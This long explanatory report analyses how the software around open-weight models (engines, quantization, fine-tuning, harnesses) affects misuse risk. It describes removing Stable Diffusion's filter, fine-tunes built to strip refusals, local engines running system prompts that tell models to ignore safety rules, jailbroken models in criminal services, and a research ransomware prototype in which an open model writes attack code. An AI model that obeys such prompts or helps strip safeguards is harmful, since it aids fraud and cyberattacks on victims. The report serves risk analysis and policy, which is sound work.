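# Does the software around open AI models change misuse risk apart from the weights?

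## The parts of an open model and three meanings of "independently"

An open-weight AI model is one whose weights anyone can download. Weights are the numbers, often billions of them, that are set during training and determine how the model responds. A developer who publishes them cannot recall the copies or monitor how people use them. For that reason, most of the debate about misuse of open models, which covers cyberattacks, fraud, weapons and nonconsensual sexual images, has been about whether to publish weights at all.

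But people need software to run a model's weights, and they often add software that shrinks the model, retrains it or connects it to other programs. Much of this software is free, and much of it comes from people who had no part in making the model. How much of the misuse risk comes from the software, then, and would anyone be safer if a developer published the weights but withheld the software?

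### From download to use

Inkling, a model that Thinking Machines Lab released in July 2026, has all the usual parts. *Welcome Inkling by Thinking Machines* (2026), a post on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, gives its size as 975 billion weights. Each weight normally takes up 16 bits, or two bytes, so the file is roughly two terabytes. To run at a usable speed, the model has to fit entirely in the memory of a computer's graphics processors (GPUs), and one set-up that Hugging Face recommends uses sixteen Nvidia H200 chips. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) puts the price of one H200 at about $32,000, so the chips alone would cost about half a million dollars.

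The downloader then needs an inference engine, a program that loads weights and produces output from them. Two common ones are llama.cpp, popular on personal computers, and vLLM, popular on servers. The engine has to support the model's architecture, the plan that fixes how the weights connect and in what order the computer applies them. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (Seger, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) lists what each component of a model allows people to do, and its entry for trained weights begins "Alone, nothing". Once people have the architecture too, they can run or fine-tune the model with very little compute. Inkling's architecture differs from the common design in several ways, but both engines could run the model on the day of release.

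Quantization makes the file smaller by storing each weight with fewer bits. Thinking Machines published a 4-bit version of Inkling, which needs 600 gigabytes, and an outside group, Unsloth, produced a 1-bit version that is 86% smaller than the original and noticeably less accurate. The saving matters more for a model of ordinary size. Google's documentation for Gemma 4, a family of open-weight models, lists the 31-billion-weight version at 69.9 gigabytes of memory with 16 bits per weight and 17.5 gigabytes with 4. The 4-bit version fits on a good gaming card, and Google supplies it ready for llama.cpp.

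Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on new data or tasks. It takes far more memory than running the model, though how much more depends on the method. LoRA (low-rank adaptation), one of the less demanding methods, leaves the original weights fixed and trains a small add-on called an adapter. The adapter is a separate file, so people can share it without sharing the model. Inkling's users don't have to run the training themselves, because Thinking Machines offers Tinker, a managed service for fine-tuning open-weight models.

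A harness is software that lets a model plan, use tools and work through a task in many steps. In one of Hugging Face's demonstrations, Inkling works on a hard mathematics problem inside Pi, a small coding harness, and uses Pi's tools. Its weights are the same as when it answers questions in a plain chat window.

The tooling consists of inference engines, quantization code, fine-tuning code and harnesses. Developers can build safeguards, the measures against harmful use, into the weights by training the model to refuse, or add them to the tooling as filters. The image generator Stable Diffusion came with a content filter in its inference code, and Seger and colleagues point out that anyone who runs the weights with different code can leave the filter out. New software may therefore increase misuse by removing a safeguard, without making the model more capable.

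### Three questions in one word

Does tooling change misuse risk independently of the weights? The word "independently" covers three questions, and they can have different answers.

With the weights fixed, the question is whether better software leads to more misuse. The tooling effect is the difference, whatever its size, between the harm done before and after someone writes a convenient program for a model file that people already have.

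Software can help a misuser even without open weights, because it can also work with closed models. AutoGPT, an early harness, ran on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which users reached over the internet. Some companies also sell hosted fine-tuning, which lets customers fine-tune a model while the provider keeps the weights. *Hazards from Increasingly Accessible Fine-Tuning of Downloadable Foundation Models* (Chan, Bucknall and colleagues, 2023) describes this as easier for beginners than doing the work themselves, because the provider supplies the computers and the training code. It was also cheap. OpenAI then charged $0.80 per 100,000 tokens (word fragments) of training data for GPT-3.5. However, the provider can inspect the data and turn a customer away, which nobody can do for a downloaded model.

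The question can also be about one developer's choice. Suppose a company publishes its weights but keeps its fine-tuning code private. If several other groups offer code that does the same job, withholding the company's code changes very little. Seger and colleagues use a test called counterfactual possession, taken from earlier work by Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe, in which one estimates how likely an attacker would be to obtain something if it were not published. For a component that others can rebuild, the relevant measure is replacement time, which is how long they take to supply what the developer withheld or withdrew.

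Tooling as a whole might multiply the misuse of open weights many times over, even if so many people write it that no single developer's code makes any difference. The futility of withholding a tool therefore doesn't show that the tool is harmless.

### Counting misuse with and without each part

Let M(W,T) be the amount of misuse when open weights are available (W = 1) or not (W = 0), and when ready-made tooling is available (T = 1) or not (T = 0). To illustrate the arithmetic with invented numbers, suppose 1,000 people would misuse a model if they could. With open weights but no ready-made tooling, 10 of them can, because they are able to write the tooling they need themselves. With both, 400 can. With tooling but no open weights, none can.

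| Invented example | No ready-made tooling (T = 0) | Ready-made tooling (T = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| No open weights (W = 0) | 0 | 0 |
| Open weights (W = 1) | 10 | 400 |

Tooling adds M(1,1) − M(1,0) = 400 − 10 = 390 misusers when the weights are open and M(0,1) − M(0,0) = 0 when they are not. Publishing the weights adds 400 misusers if the tooling is available and 10 if it is not. Economists call such things complements because each has a larger effect when the other is present.

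So no fixed share of the 400 belongs to either part. If the weights arrive first, they account for 10 misusers and the tooling for 390, but if the tooling arrives first, it accounts for none and the weights for all 400. Averaging the two orders credits the tooling with 195 and the weights with 205, but these averages don't predict what would happen if somebody removed a part. In a world that has both, removing the weights would stop 400 people and removing the tooling would stop 390. Those two figures add up to nearly twice the number of misusers, so a claim like "half of the risk comes from the software" has no clear meaning.

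The zero for tooling alone is probably the least realistic number in the table. If 50 of the thousand could get what they wanted by attaching a harness to a closed model, M(0,1) would be 50. Open weights would then add 350 misusers instead of 400, and the tooling would have some effect even without open weights.

No single developer controls T, either. T is 1 if anyone offers ready-made tooling, so a company that withholds its tooling changes T to 0 only if it is the sole supplier, and only until someone else builds a replacement. In the invented case, withholding a component that others could rebuild in two weeks would hold back 390 people for two weeks. If rebuilding took two years, withholding it would be a serious safety measure.

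### The starting positions

The works that framed this discussion contain arguments about these quantities but no measurements. Seger and colleagues give reasons to think that M(1,0), misuse with weights and no ready-made tooling, is well above zero. In their view, anyone with the right technical background who has the weights and architecture can write inference code or modify existing code, and that code need not match what the developer used. They noted in 2023 that a language model such as ChatGPT could already generate such code. They put the knowledge needed for fine-tuning at about the level of a graduate course in machine learning, and said some practical experience helps when training goes wrong.

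They also compare what it costs to replace each part. They estimate that the largest version of Llama 2, a Meta model, cost between $1.7 million and $3.4 million to train, while answering a 750-word prompt cost between 0.2 and 6 cents. Someone who has the weights can write the missing code, but someone who has only the code needs millions of dollars to replace the weights. Meta put people in this second position when it released the code for its first LLaMA model but gave the weights only to approved researchers. The weights leaked about a week later.

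The claim that a skilled person can write the code looks strongest for small models of a standard design. Getting a 31-billion-weight model to run on one card is a modest project. Spreading nearly a trillion weights of an unfamiliar design over sixteen chips is a much bigger one, even with a good coding model's help, so ready-made engines probably matter to skilled people in that case too.

Chan and colleagues argue that easier fine-tuning raises hazard, by which they mean the severity and prevalence of sources of harm. They model would-be attackers as small non-state groups that differ in how much they stand to gain from an attack after subtracting the money and effort it takes. The gains depend on the attackers' motives, which fine-tuning does not alter. But a fine-tuned model can coach attackers, which reduces the money and effort needed and makes an attack seem worthwhile to more of them.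 Defenders get cheaper fine-tuning too, but Chan and colleagues argue that the most likely defenders are states, which already have money for computing. States mostly lack a way to trace an attack to its source, and for that they need sensors in the right places more than better models. They are less sure about cybersecurity, where cheap fine-tuning might help defenders find flaws before attackers do.

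Their argument supports a tooling effect but undercuts the case for withholding code. They list gathering training data and writing fine-tuning code as barriers of expertise, and they expect the code to be relatively insignificant because tutorials and free frameworks are widely available. Data may be the main obstacle, depending on the subject. If so, M(1,1) is large and one developer's fine-tuning script hardly affects it.

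They also consider the objection that progress will soon let anyone train a capable model from scratch. They calculate that if a model cost $100 million to train and the price halved every nine months, the price would still take about 12 years to fall to $1,000. A misuser who had to train a replacement for the weights would therefore face a long wait, but another developer may supply one much sooner. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) cites an estimate that open-weight models trail the best closed ones by six months to a year.

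Solaiman and colleagues distinguish releasing a component from making it accessible, and divide access into resourcing (chips, storage, running costs), technical usability (interfaces, libraries, the skill a user needs) and utility (languages, length of input and so on). A fully released model can still be out of reach for nearly everyone. Interfaces and helper programs make it accessible to good and bad users alike: "Malicious actors have equal access to open tools". Solaiman and colleagues also observe that a layperson cannot carry out a sophisticated attack without first gaining skill, and that even setting up an open-weight model with no interface takes technical knowledge. This suggests that M(1,0) is small for most people, which is compatible with what Seger and colleagues say because they were writing about people who already have the skill.

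Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, ask for evidence of marginal risk, the risk that a release adds beyond what existing models and other technologies already allow. Their framework has six steps: identify the threat and the people behind it, establish the existing risk, establish the existing defences, show what the open model adds, consider how easily defences could adapt, and state the uncertainties. They checked seven earlier studies of misuse against it and found the analysis incomplete in six. Applying the framework themselves, they judged the marginal risk low for automated discovery of software flaws and considerable for altered sexual images. They made the judgement about software flaws in February 2024, partly because they knew of no attacker who had used an open model that way, so it is weak evidence about the models of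 late 2026.

Marginal risk is the risk with a release minus the risk without it, so it depends on what else is available at the time. In the invented example, the marginal risk of publishing weights is 400 if the tooling exists and 10 if it does not. Zhang notes that such comparisons need a shared baseline, which is often hard to establish. A sequence of releases makes this harder because each one becomes part of the baseline for the next. A tenth fine-tuning library adds almost no risk beyond the first nine, even though the ten together may account for most of the tooling effect.

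### Who gains from ready-made software

The 1,000 people in the example are not alike. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), written jointly by the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese model developer Z.AI, sorts the people who might misuse an open model into four tiers.

Ordinary users do not modify weights. They rely on existing inference engines, published jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards) and other ready-made resources. They can do nothing with a file of weights without such software, so the tooling effect should be largest for them. Skilled developers work on a single machine with public tools for LoRA and other kinds of model editing. Without these tools, some could write their own, but many would give up or take much longer. Professional teams have the engineers to fine-tune a whole model and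 build their own harnesses, so public tooling mostly saves them time. Well-resourced actors have expertise, private data, money and computing power on the scale of a model developer's own team, so public tooling should hardly matter to them.

The invented thousand might divide up like this:

| Tier | People | Can act with weights alone | Can act with weights and tooling | Tooling effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
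| Ordinary users | 900 | 0 | 310 | 310 |
| Skilled developers | 85 | 3 | 75 | 72 |
| Professional teams | 12 | 4 | 12 | 8 |
| Well-resourced actors | 3 | 3 | 3 | 0 |

If Seger and colleagues are right, 3 is far too low a figure for the skilled developers, and a higher one would shrink the tooling effect. A bigger problem is that the table counts people rather than harm. Three well-resourced actors may be able to do more damage than 310 ordinary users, so tooling could account for nearly all of the misusers but only a small part of the worst harm. Tse and colleagues say that running and fine-tuning the largest open-weight models takes so much computing power and expertise that the risk from those models lies mainly with well-resourced actors. Renting computing power lowers that barrier somewhat. Hugging Face, for example, offers a ready-made set-up for Inkling-Small, a version with 276 billion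 weights, at $22 an hour.

Zhang complains that people who test for dangerous capabilities tend not to say what kind of attacker they assume, and proposes describing attackers by six attributes: technical sophistication, prior knowledge of the subject, organisation, infrastructure, money and time horizon. Tooling makes up for some of these better than others. A good inference engine can make up for a lack of technical sophistication, and quantization for a lack of money, but neither makes up for poor organisation. Time horizon matters particularly when a component is withheld, because a group that can wait a year loses almost nothing if the component is missing for two weeks.

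The tiers also supply one another, which Tse and colleagues consider more important than any tier alone. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), many users lack the skill or the incentive to remove safeguards from an open-weight model. They may not need either, because a professional team can strip the safeguards once and upload the modified model. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) records thousands of open-weight text models that people have fine-tuned specifically to disable safeguards. Keeping fine-tuning code away from ordinary users would not stop them from running these models, since the only tooling they need is an inference engine.

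## Inference engines: running a model without its developer

The developer of a closed model runs the inference engine on its own machines, and users see only the output. If the model is open, users can run the engine themselves. The developer then loses most of its ways to stop misuse, which depend on the developer running the engine.

### From a prompt to an answer

The engine first reads the weights from disk into memory and arranges them according to the model's architecture. A weight file is mostly labelled tables of numbers, so the engine needs its own code for every operation in the architecture. If one operation is missing, the model won't run properly.

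A language model only continues text, so the engine next has to turn the conversation into a single text. It joins the standing instructions (the system prompt), the earlier messages and the new message, and puts special markers where each speaker starts and stops. Developers train a chat model on one layout, called the chat format, and the answers tend to get worse if the engine uses another.

The engine cuts this text into tokens and runs them through the network, which produces a score z for every token in its vocabulary, often more than 100,000 of them. It converts the scores into probabilities:

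p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

Whoever runs the engine can set T, the temperature. Suppose only two tokens have a real chance of coming next, with scores of 2 and 1. The first has a probability of 73% at T = 1 and 88% at T = 0.5. The engine picks one token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process until it picks a token that marks the end of the answer.

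An engine that reprocessed the whole text for each new token would repeat most of its work. With a prompt of 1,000 tokens and an answer of 500, it would process 1,000 tokens to get the first new one, 1,001 to get the second and so on, for a total of 624,750. Engines avoid this by storing the intermediate results for each token (the "KV cache") and reusing them, which reduces the total to 1,499. The cache takes up extra memory, about 130 kilobytes per token for the 8-billion-weight version of Meta's Llama 3.1, or roughly half a gigabyte for a text of 4,000 tokens.

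Finally, the engine passes the output to a person or another program. According to the developer site SitePoint, llama.cpp includes a small server that accepts requests in the same format as OpenAI's online service. Developers can therefore often switch a program or harness from a hosted model to a local one with very little work.

### A desktop and a server

Engines for personal machines and engines for servers go through the same steps but are built for different purposes. llama.cpp is designed to run a model on whatever hardware a person has, including a laptop with no separate graphics card. Ollama, which grew out of llama.cpp, adds simple installation and a catalogue of models. vLLM is designed to produce as many answers per hour as possible on expensive chips.

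To produce one token for one user, a machine has to read nearly all the model's weights from memory, so memory speed limits how fast it can generate text. SitePoint gives rough estimates for an 8-billion-weight model stored at 4 bits per weight, a file of about 4.9 gigabytes that needs about 7 gigabytes of memory to run. An Apple M2 Pro chip can read about 200 gigabytes per second, which allows about 41 tokens per second, and SitePoint estimates 35 to 45. Its estimates are 90 to 120 for an Nvidia RTX 4090, a gaming card, and 8 to 12 for a 16-core processor with no graphics card, which is still faster than most people read.

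At 100 tokens per second, a model takes just under three hours to generate a million tokens. If the computer draws 500 watts and electricity costs 15 cents per kilowatt-hour, that comes to about 20 cents, so cost hardly matters for a small model on a machine that someone already owns.

It matters more for large models, where the server engine makes a big difference. vLLM reads the weights once to compute the next token for many requests together. It also divides the stored intermediate results into small blocks, so it doesn't have to reserve memory for text the model may never produce. If a rented machine costs $22 an hour, the price of the Inkling-Small set-up, and produces 50 tokens per second for a single request, a million tokens would cost about $122. If it could serve 50 requests at once without slowing down, they would cost $2.44. Real machines do slow down, but serving requests together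 still saves a lot.

A spammer who wants 10,000 messages can spread the cost of running a large model across them, because the messages don't depend on one another and can be generated at the same time. A misuser with only one conversation open bears the whole cost alone. That person will often find it cheaper to buy access from a company that hosts open models for many customers, but will then be relying on a provider again.

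### What comes from the weights and what from the engine

A company that hosts a model can log what people ask, ban accounts and filter the model's inputs and outputs. Seger and colleagues give this as the reason some laboratories offer access only through an API, an interface that lets other programs send requests to a model on the company's machines. When someone runs the model on their own computer, the developer can't log requests, ban the user or add a filter that the user can't remove.

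All of this follows from holding the weights. It would be just as true of someone who wrote their own engine, and withholding llama.cpp from that person would not restore any logging.

The engine mostly changes how many people can run a model. Without one, a user has to understand the architecture, write code for each operation, get the chat format right and make the result fast enough to use. A skilled programmer can do this for a small model. In 2023, Andrej Karpathy wrote a working engine for Llama 2 models in well under a thousand lines of C. Few people who want to write scam messages could do the same, but with Ollama they don't need to. Ready-made engines also make models usable on more hardware, since a simple program written by one person would probably be much slower than llama.cpp on the same laptop.

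In the earlier notation, there is no oversight when W = 1, whatever the value of T, and the engine increases the number of people who can take advantage of this.

### Safeguards in the inference code

The content filter in Stable Diffusion's inference code ran after the model had finished an image. It converted the image into a list of numbers describing its content, compared that list with stored lists for forbidden concepts, most of them sexual, and returned a black picture if a match was close enough. The weights could produce the image with or without the filter, which a user could switch off by deleting one line of code.

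Deleting the line took no special skill, and most people didn't need to, because they could use someone else's interface that never included the filter. Keeping the original inference code private wouldn't have helped, since the people who wrote replacements would have had no reason to add a filter.

The same filter would have been much stronger on the company's own servers, where customers can try to fool it but cannot remove it because they have no access to the code. A filter's protection depends heavily on whose computer it runs on, so a safety test of a hosted product is weak evidence of how safe the same model will be once people can download it.

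Safeguards trained into the weights are included in the download. A language model trained to refuse certain requests will also refuse them in llama.cpp and vLLM, and users can't remove those refusals by editing the engine's content rules, because these engines have none. They have to persuade the model to comply or change the weights by fine-tuning. Both are harder than deleting a line of code, though Seger and colleagues wrote in 2023 that no method could reliably prevent people from circumventing the safeguards on an openly released model.

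Another weakness of trained refusals is that they depend only on the text the model is given. A provider can look at everything an account has sent over a month and notice a pattern, but a model on a private computer has no such record unless somebody supplies it.

A default filter can still be useful. It keeps people from seeing things they never asked for, and some merely curious users will leave it on. But it does very little to stop someone determined to make an image it blocks.

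### Local engines in the wild

Private use of a local engine leaves no record with any provider, so nobody can count it directly. Researchers can count engines left open to the internet, as the security companies SentinelOne and Censys did for Ollama. SentinelOne's *Silent Brothers* reports that 293 days of scanning found 175,108 different machines in 130 countries. According to The Hacker News's coverage of the study (2026), a little over 30% of them were in China.

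Fewer machines were available at any one time than the headline figure suggests. More than a third were observed only once, while about 23,000 appeared over a hundred times each, accounting for roughly three quarters of all observations. Most of the machines ran familiar models, most often from Meta's Llama family. The most common size was between 8 and 14 billion weights, and models of that size are far weaker than the best open ones. Nearly half of the machines advertised support for tool calling, which lets a model ask for a connected program to run.

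By default, Ollama accepts requests only from the computer it runs on, so each of these machines was open because someone had changed a setting. The scan therefore misses everyone who kept the default, presumably most users, and the real number of local installations could be many times larger. Competent misusers would also have little reason to leave a machine open to strangers.

Only a small part of the study concerns the owners' intentions. SentinelOne found at least 201 machines, about one in 870, with a standard system prompt that instructed the model to ignore its safety rules. The true number may be higher because the researchers could read the prompt only on machines that exposed it. Owners who want an uncensored chatbot do not necessarily use it to commit crimes.

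The bigger worry in the study is intruders. A stranger who finds an open machine can use its model for free, without an account, while the owner pays for the electricity. The intruder doesn't need to download the weights, own a graphics card or know how to install Ollama. For the intruder, the owner's local engine is closer to a hosted service that nobody is watching. Convenient software seems to create a risk of its own here, because it let many people who may not have known how to secure a server run one.

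Some people are looking for such machines. ThaiCERT's *Over 91,000 AI Attack Attempts Detected, Targeting Ollama and OpenAI-Related Systems* (2026) reports that the security company GreyNoise set up decoy AI servers and logged 91,403 attack sessions between October 2025 and January 2026. Analysts judged that most of the sessions were reconnaissance. Neither study measured how much spam, fraud or hacking people then did with the machines they found.

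The best-known case of malware built around a local engine turned out to be research. In August 2025, the security company ESET (2025) announced the first known AI-powered ransomware, which it called PromptLock. Ransomware locks or steals a victim's files and demands payment. PromptLock used OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-20b, which it accessed through Ollama, to write parts of its malicious code during the attack. ESET had found samples on VirusTotal, a site where people upload suspicious files for checking, but had not seen any in a real attack.

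On September 3 ESET added that a group of academics had contacted it, and that their prototype closely resembled the samples. *Ransomware 3.0* (Raz, Udeshi and colleagues, 2025) describes the prototype, a program from New York University that passed every decision in an attack to a language model. The researchers tested it in settings that imitated a personal computer, a company's machine and an industrial controller. They found that open models could produce working components and carry the attack through without a human operator, although the models refused some requests. The experiment started from a machine the attacker had already broken into, so it didn't test the break-in.

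PromptLock is therefore not evidence that criminals were using Ollama in 2025. But the reasons Raz and colleagues give for testing only open models do help separate the role of the weights from that of the engine. One reason is that cloud providers block requests related to ransomware and may suspend the account, which depends on who holds the weights. The other is that anyone with ordinary hardware can download an open model and run it, which depends partly on the engine. The choice of engine hardly mattered, though, because the program could use any local or cloud service that accepted the standard request format.

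The model also didn't have to be on the victim's computer. The study assumes that the victim's machine can reach a model over the internet, whether the attacker or a cloud company hosts it. ESET likewise said in its press release that the malware reached the model through an API, which delivered the scripts to the infected device. So an attacker would need one machine that can run the model, and the victims' hardware would make no difference.

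Criminals also use closed models heavily. Google has described HONESTCUE, a malware family that requests code from Google's own Gemini through its API, and Xanthorox, an underground service that was advertised as an independent model but relied on jailbroken commercial ones. Lawfare reports that a single hacker used two closed models, Anthropic's Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.2, against at least 14 companies. According to the security company Rapid7, the criminal market mixes open-weight models with stolen AI accounts and hijacked API keys, and some of its products are just public models sold at inflated prices. A buyer may not know whether a service runs on a local engine.

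By July 2026, researchers had told Axios that open-weight models were approaching the hacking ability of the leading closed ones. Axios' *AI-powered cybercrime is getting easier* (2026) lists this narrowing gap as one of three trends behind the growth in AI-assisted attacks, because it gives attackers more options outside monitored services.

In November the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported that attacks of this kind had increased, and *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) quotes the agency as having seen a marked rise since September. The NCSC's post, *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026), describes attackers using "agentic offensive frameworks", harnesses that people originally built to test their own defences. The agency attributed the lower cost of attacks largely to the wide availability of these frameworks, "combined with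 cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". One of them, Artex, was reportedly used in a compromise of the European Commission in October.

This is much better evidence of real misuse than PromptLock, but it is limited as evidence about local engines, because "open models" covers models that attackers run at home, on a rented server or through a company that hosts them cheaply. Attackers can also go through illegal resellers, often to use closed models that somebody else is paying for. The NCSC gave no breakdown of these routes. It said that the attackers were not exploiting any new kinds of weakness, and that good basic security would prevent nearly everything it had seen.

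The statement does support the idea that the frameworks and local engines are complements. The frameworks need a model that is cheap and won't get the attacker banned, and a local engine is one way to provide it. If local engines were unavailable, some attackers would switch to resold access, so the engines' tooling effect includes only the misuse that would stop.

### When the weights come out before the engine is ready

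A cleaner way to measure that effect would be to find a model whose weights were public for a while before a common engine could run it. Alibaba's Qwen3-Next, with 80 billion weights, is a good candidate. Alibaba released it in September 2025 with an unusual architecture that vLLM supported immediately, but llama.cpp didn't support it until late November, about eleven weeks later. The weights stayed the same while the software for personal machines changed, which is the comparison needed to measure the effect of tooling.

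The obvious test is to compare Qwen3-Next's weekly downloads before and after llama.cpp added support for it with those of a similar model that llama.cpp had supported from the start. The second model accounts for the way interest in any release fades with time. If Qwen3-Next's downloads jumped in late November and the other model's did not, llama.cpp support would be the likely cause.

Even then, the result would need careful interpretation. Many copies in GGUF, the file format that llama.cpp uses, would appear around the date of support because they had been of little use before it, so counting them would greatly exaggerate the effect. Some people could run Qwen3-Next on Apple computers during the gap, using Apple's MLX software, so the model was never entirely unavailable on personal computers. And someone who downloads Qwen3-Next in December may have been running a different model in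 October, in which case the engine changed their choice of model but not their ability to do harm. Counts of modified models, or of new models of any kind on criminal forums, would be more informative, but the numbers for one release might be too small to show an effect.

The eleven weeks are a rough estimate of how long it takes to replace missing engine support. Nobody was holding llama.cpp support back. Volunteers had the weights and a working reference version in other software, but they still needed that long to support an unfamiliar design. Inkling had no such gap. Once the engine supports a model, the second wait, for someone to make a smaller copy, is usually shorter. SitePoint says such copies have sometimes trailed the original release by days or weeks.

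A developer could therefore try to slow down local use by choosing a strange architecture and publishing no code for it. This might delay local use by some weeks, perhaps more if the design were hard to work out from the weights alone. The delay would probably be shorter now, because coding models have become much better at this sort of work since 2025. Withholding the code would also annoy every honest user.

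### Who controls llama.cpp

Georgi Gerganov, who started llama.cpp, now works for Hugging Face. SitePoint reports that Hugging Face acquired his company, GGML.ai, along with the team that maintains llama.cpp and ggml, the library that does its calculations. Both projects keep their MIT licence, which allows anyone to copy, change and redistribute the code. Hugging Face, the largest site for sharing open models, therefore employs the people who maintain the main program for running them at home. The deal did not include vLLM, which is a separate project.

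On September 3, 2026, Nvidia's chief executive announced in *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face* (Huang, 2026) that Nvidia had agreed to buy Hugging Face for $12.93 billion. Huang promised that the site would stay open to models from every developer and would not require Nvidia's chips.

Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face has not closed. Stan (2026), in *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports*, says the US Justice Department is asking whether the purchase would let Nvidia "capture a fundamental distribution point for AI" and use it to hurt rivals. These questions concern competition, not misuse. As of December 4, the companies still expected to complete the deal in the first half of 2027 if regulators agree, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Still Targets First-Half 2027 Close for Hugging Face Deal* (2026).

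Whoever owns llama.cpp will have limited power over misuse. An owner could add a content filter to the official version, but the licence lets anyone publish a version without it, much as people did with Stable Diffusion. Existing copies would still run existing models. The owner's main influence is over support for new architectures, because it pays the people who know the code best and can decide what they work on first. If they declined to support a dangerous model, others would have to do the work, which could take weeks or months for a difficult design, judging by Qwen3-Next. Nvidia sells the chips that people use to run models, so it has little commercial reason to make local use harder.

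## Quantization: less memory and altered behaviour

Quantization makes many open models small enough to run on a home computer. It also slightly alters nearly every weight, so the model a person runs at home is not quite the one the developer tested.

### Rounding the weights

The basic method takes a block of weights, divides each weight w by a scale s and rounds the result to an integer q. The file stores the integers and the scale, and the engine multiplies them to get an approximate weight back:

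q = round(w / s), recovered weight = s × q

For example, dividing the block (0.70, −0.33, 0.12) by s = 0.10 gives (7, −3.3, 1.2), which rounds to (7, −3, 1). Multiplying by 0.10 then gives (0.70, −0.30, 0.10), so the first weight is recovered exactly and the others are off by 0.03 and 0.02. Four bits can represent 16 integers, here −8 to 7, so a scale of 0.10 is just large enough to represent the largest weight, 0.70.

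Eight bits can represent 256 integers, so the scale can be about 0.0055, and the restored block is roughly (0.70, −0.331, 0.121). Two bits can represent only −2, −1, 0 and 1. A scale of 0.70 preserves the largest weight, but the other two round to zero.

The scales also take up space. A 16-bit scale shared by 32 weights adds half a bit per weight, which is part of the reason a "4-bit" file of the 8-billion-weight Llama 3.1 is 4.9 gigabytes instead of 4.

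Better methods use the same number of bits but choose the integers more carefully. GPTQ goes through each layer in order and adjusts the weights it has not yet rounded to make up for the errors so far. Suppose two weights, 0.34 and 0.14, always receive the same input, so only their sum of 0.48 matters. Plain rounding gives 0.30 and 0.10, whose sum is 0.08 too low. Adding the first weight's error of 0.04 to the second weight before rounding it gives 0.30 and 0.20, whose sum is only 0.02 too high. GPTQ runs sample text through the model to find which inputs tend to occur together. The related method AWQ uses sample text to find the most important weights and reduce their rounding error.

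The most popular GGUF formats, called k-quants, need no sample text. *Mind the Gap* (Egashira, Staab and colleagues, 2025) describes how they work. The program splits the weights into blocks of 16 or 32, tries several scales for each block and keeps the one with the smallest total error, usually counting errors in large weights more heavily. Some versions also add an offset to each block. The program then quantizes the scales themselves to save space, and it can give some layers more bits than others.

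### What fits on which machine

A model's size in bytes is its number of weights times the bits per weight, divided by eight. A model with 70 billion weights therefore takes 140 gigabytes at 16 bits and 35 gigabytes at 4 bits. Quantization's scaling factors and the stored results of earlier tokens take additional memory.

Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, is far bigger, with 2.8 trillion weights according to its model card, *Kimi-K3.1-Pro*. It led all open-weight models on December 3, 2026, according to Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026). The table shows the same arithmetic for both models, using Nvidia H200 chips, which have 141 gigabytes of memory each and usually come in servers of eight.

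| Bits per weight | 70 billion weights | Hardware | 2.8 trillion weights | Hardware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 140 GB | Two 80 GB data-centre chips | 5,600 GB | 48 H200s |
| 4 | 35 GB | Two 24 GB gaming cards | 1,400 GB | 16 H200s |
| 2.5 | 22 GB | One 32 GB gaming card | 875 GB | 8 H200s |

At the earlier price of about $32,000 per H200, the chips for the large model would cost roughly $1.5 million at 16 bits, $512,000 at 4 bits and $256,000 at 2.5 bits. The 2.5-bit figure is realistic. The previous model, Kimi K3, also has 2.8 trillion weights, and an outside group's 2.5-bit copy of it, QuantTrio's *Kimi-K3-Cubic-2.5Bit*, runs on one server with eight H200s.

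The 16-bit row is mainly a reference point. Nvidia describes K3 as trained for 4-bit weights from the supervised fine-tuning stage onward, so 4-bit is its normal precision.

K3 uses only 104 billion of its weights for any one token, according to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* model card, but different tokens need different weights, so the computer needs access to all of them. Someone could keep a 4-bit copy on a fast disk at home, but the computer would have to read about 52 gigabytes from it for each token. At 7 gigabytes per second, a 500-token answer would take about an hour. Quantization therefore lets a hobbyist run the 70-billion-weight model, but it only makes the leading model affordable to a smaller company or a well-funded group.

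Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimates that a home machine with a single top gaming card, such as Nvidia's RTX 5090, can run models that match the best models of 6 to 12 months earlier. Its data end in August 2025, and Epoch warns that the real lag may be somewhat longer because developers are more likely to optimise small models for particular tests. For open-weight models of any size, Epoch gives an average lag of four months since January 2026. Raschka, using a different index, put Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind on December 3.

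Epoch's data also allow a rough estimate of how much of this is due to quantization. The RTX 5090 has 32 gigabytes of memory, just enough for about 15 billion weights at 16 bits. At 4 bits, it can easily hold the 32-billion-weight models on Epoch's list. The best model on the list with 15 billion weights or fewer scored 45 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines several tests, and the best of any size scored 53. The first leading closed models in Epoch's data to reach those scores came out eight weeks apart, in December 2024 and January 2025.

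So quantization may have put the owner of the best gaming card only about two months ahead, and slightly less if quantizing the larger model lowered its score. Owners of smaller cards probably gain more, because without quantization they could run only very small models. Quantization also speeds up generation, because the machine reads fewer bytes per token. QLoRA saves a similar amount of memory during fine-tuning by training an adapter on top of a quantized model.

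### What the model loses

At 8 bits the loss is small, even with plain rounding. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, measured how well two 7-billion-weight models answered questions about material they had learned. Plain rounding to 8 bits lowered the scores from 55.2 to 54.1 for one model and from 66.9 to 65.7 for the other, and plain rounding to 4 bits lowered them to 48.2 and 50.5.

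K-quants do better at 4 bits, judging by Egashira and colleagues' results for an 8-billion-weight Llama 3.1. MMLU is a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, and HumanEval is a set of short programming problems.

| GGUF version | MMLU, before and after | HumanEval, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| 6-bit | 65.7 → 65.5 | 39.0 → 37.8 |
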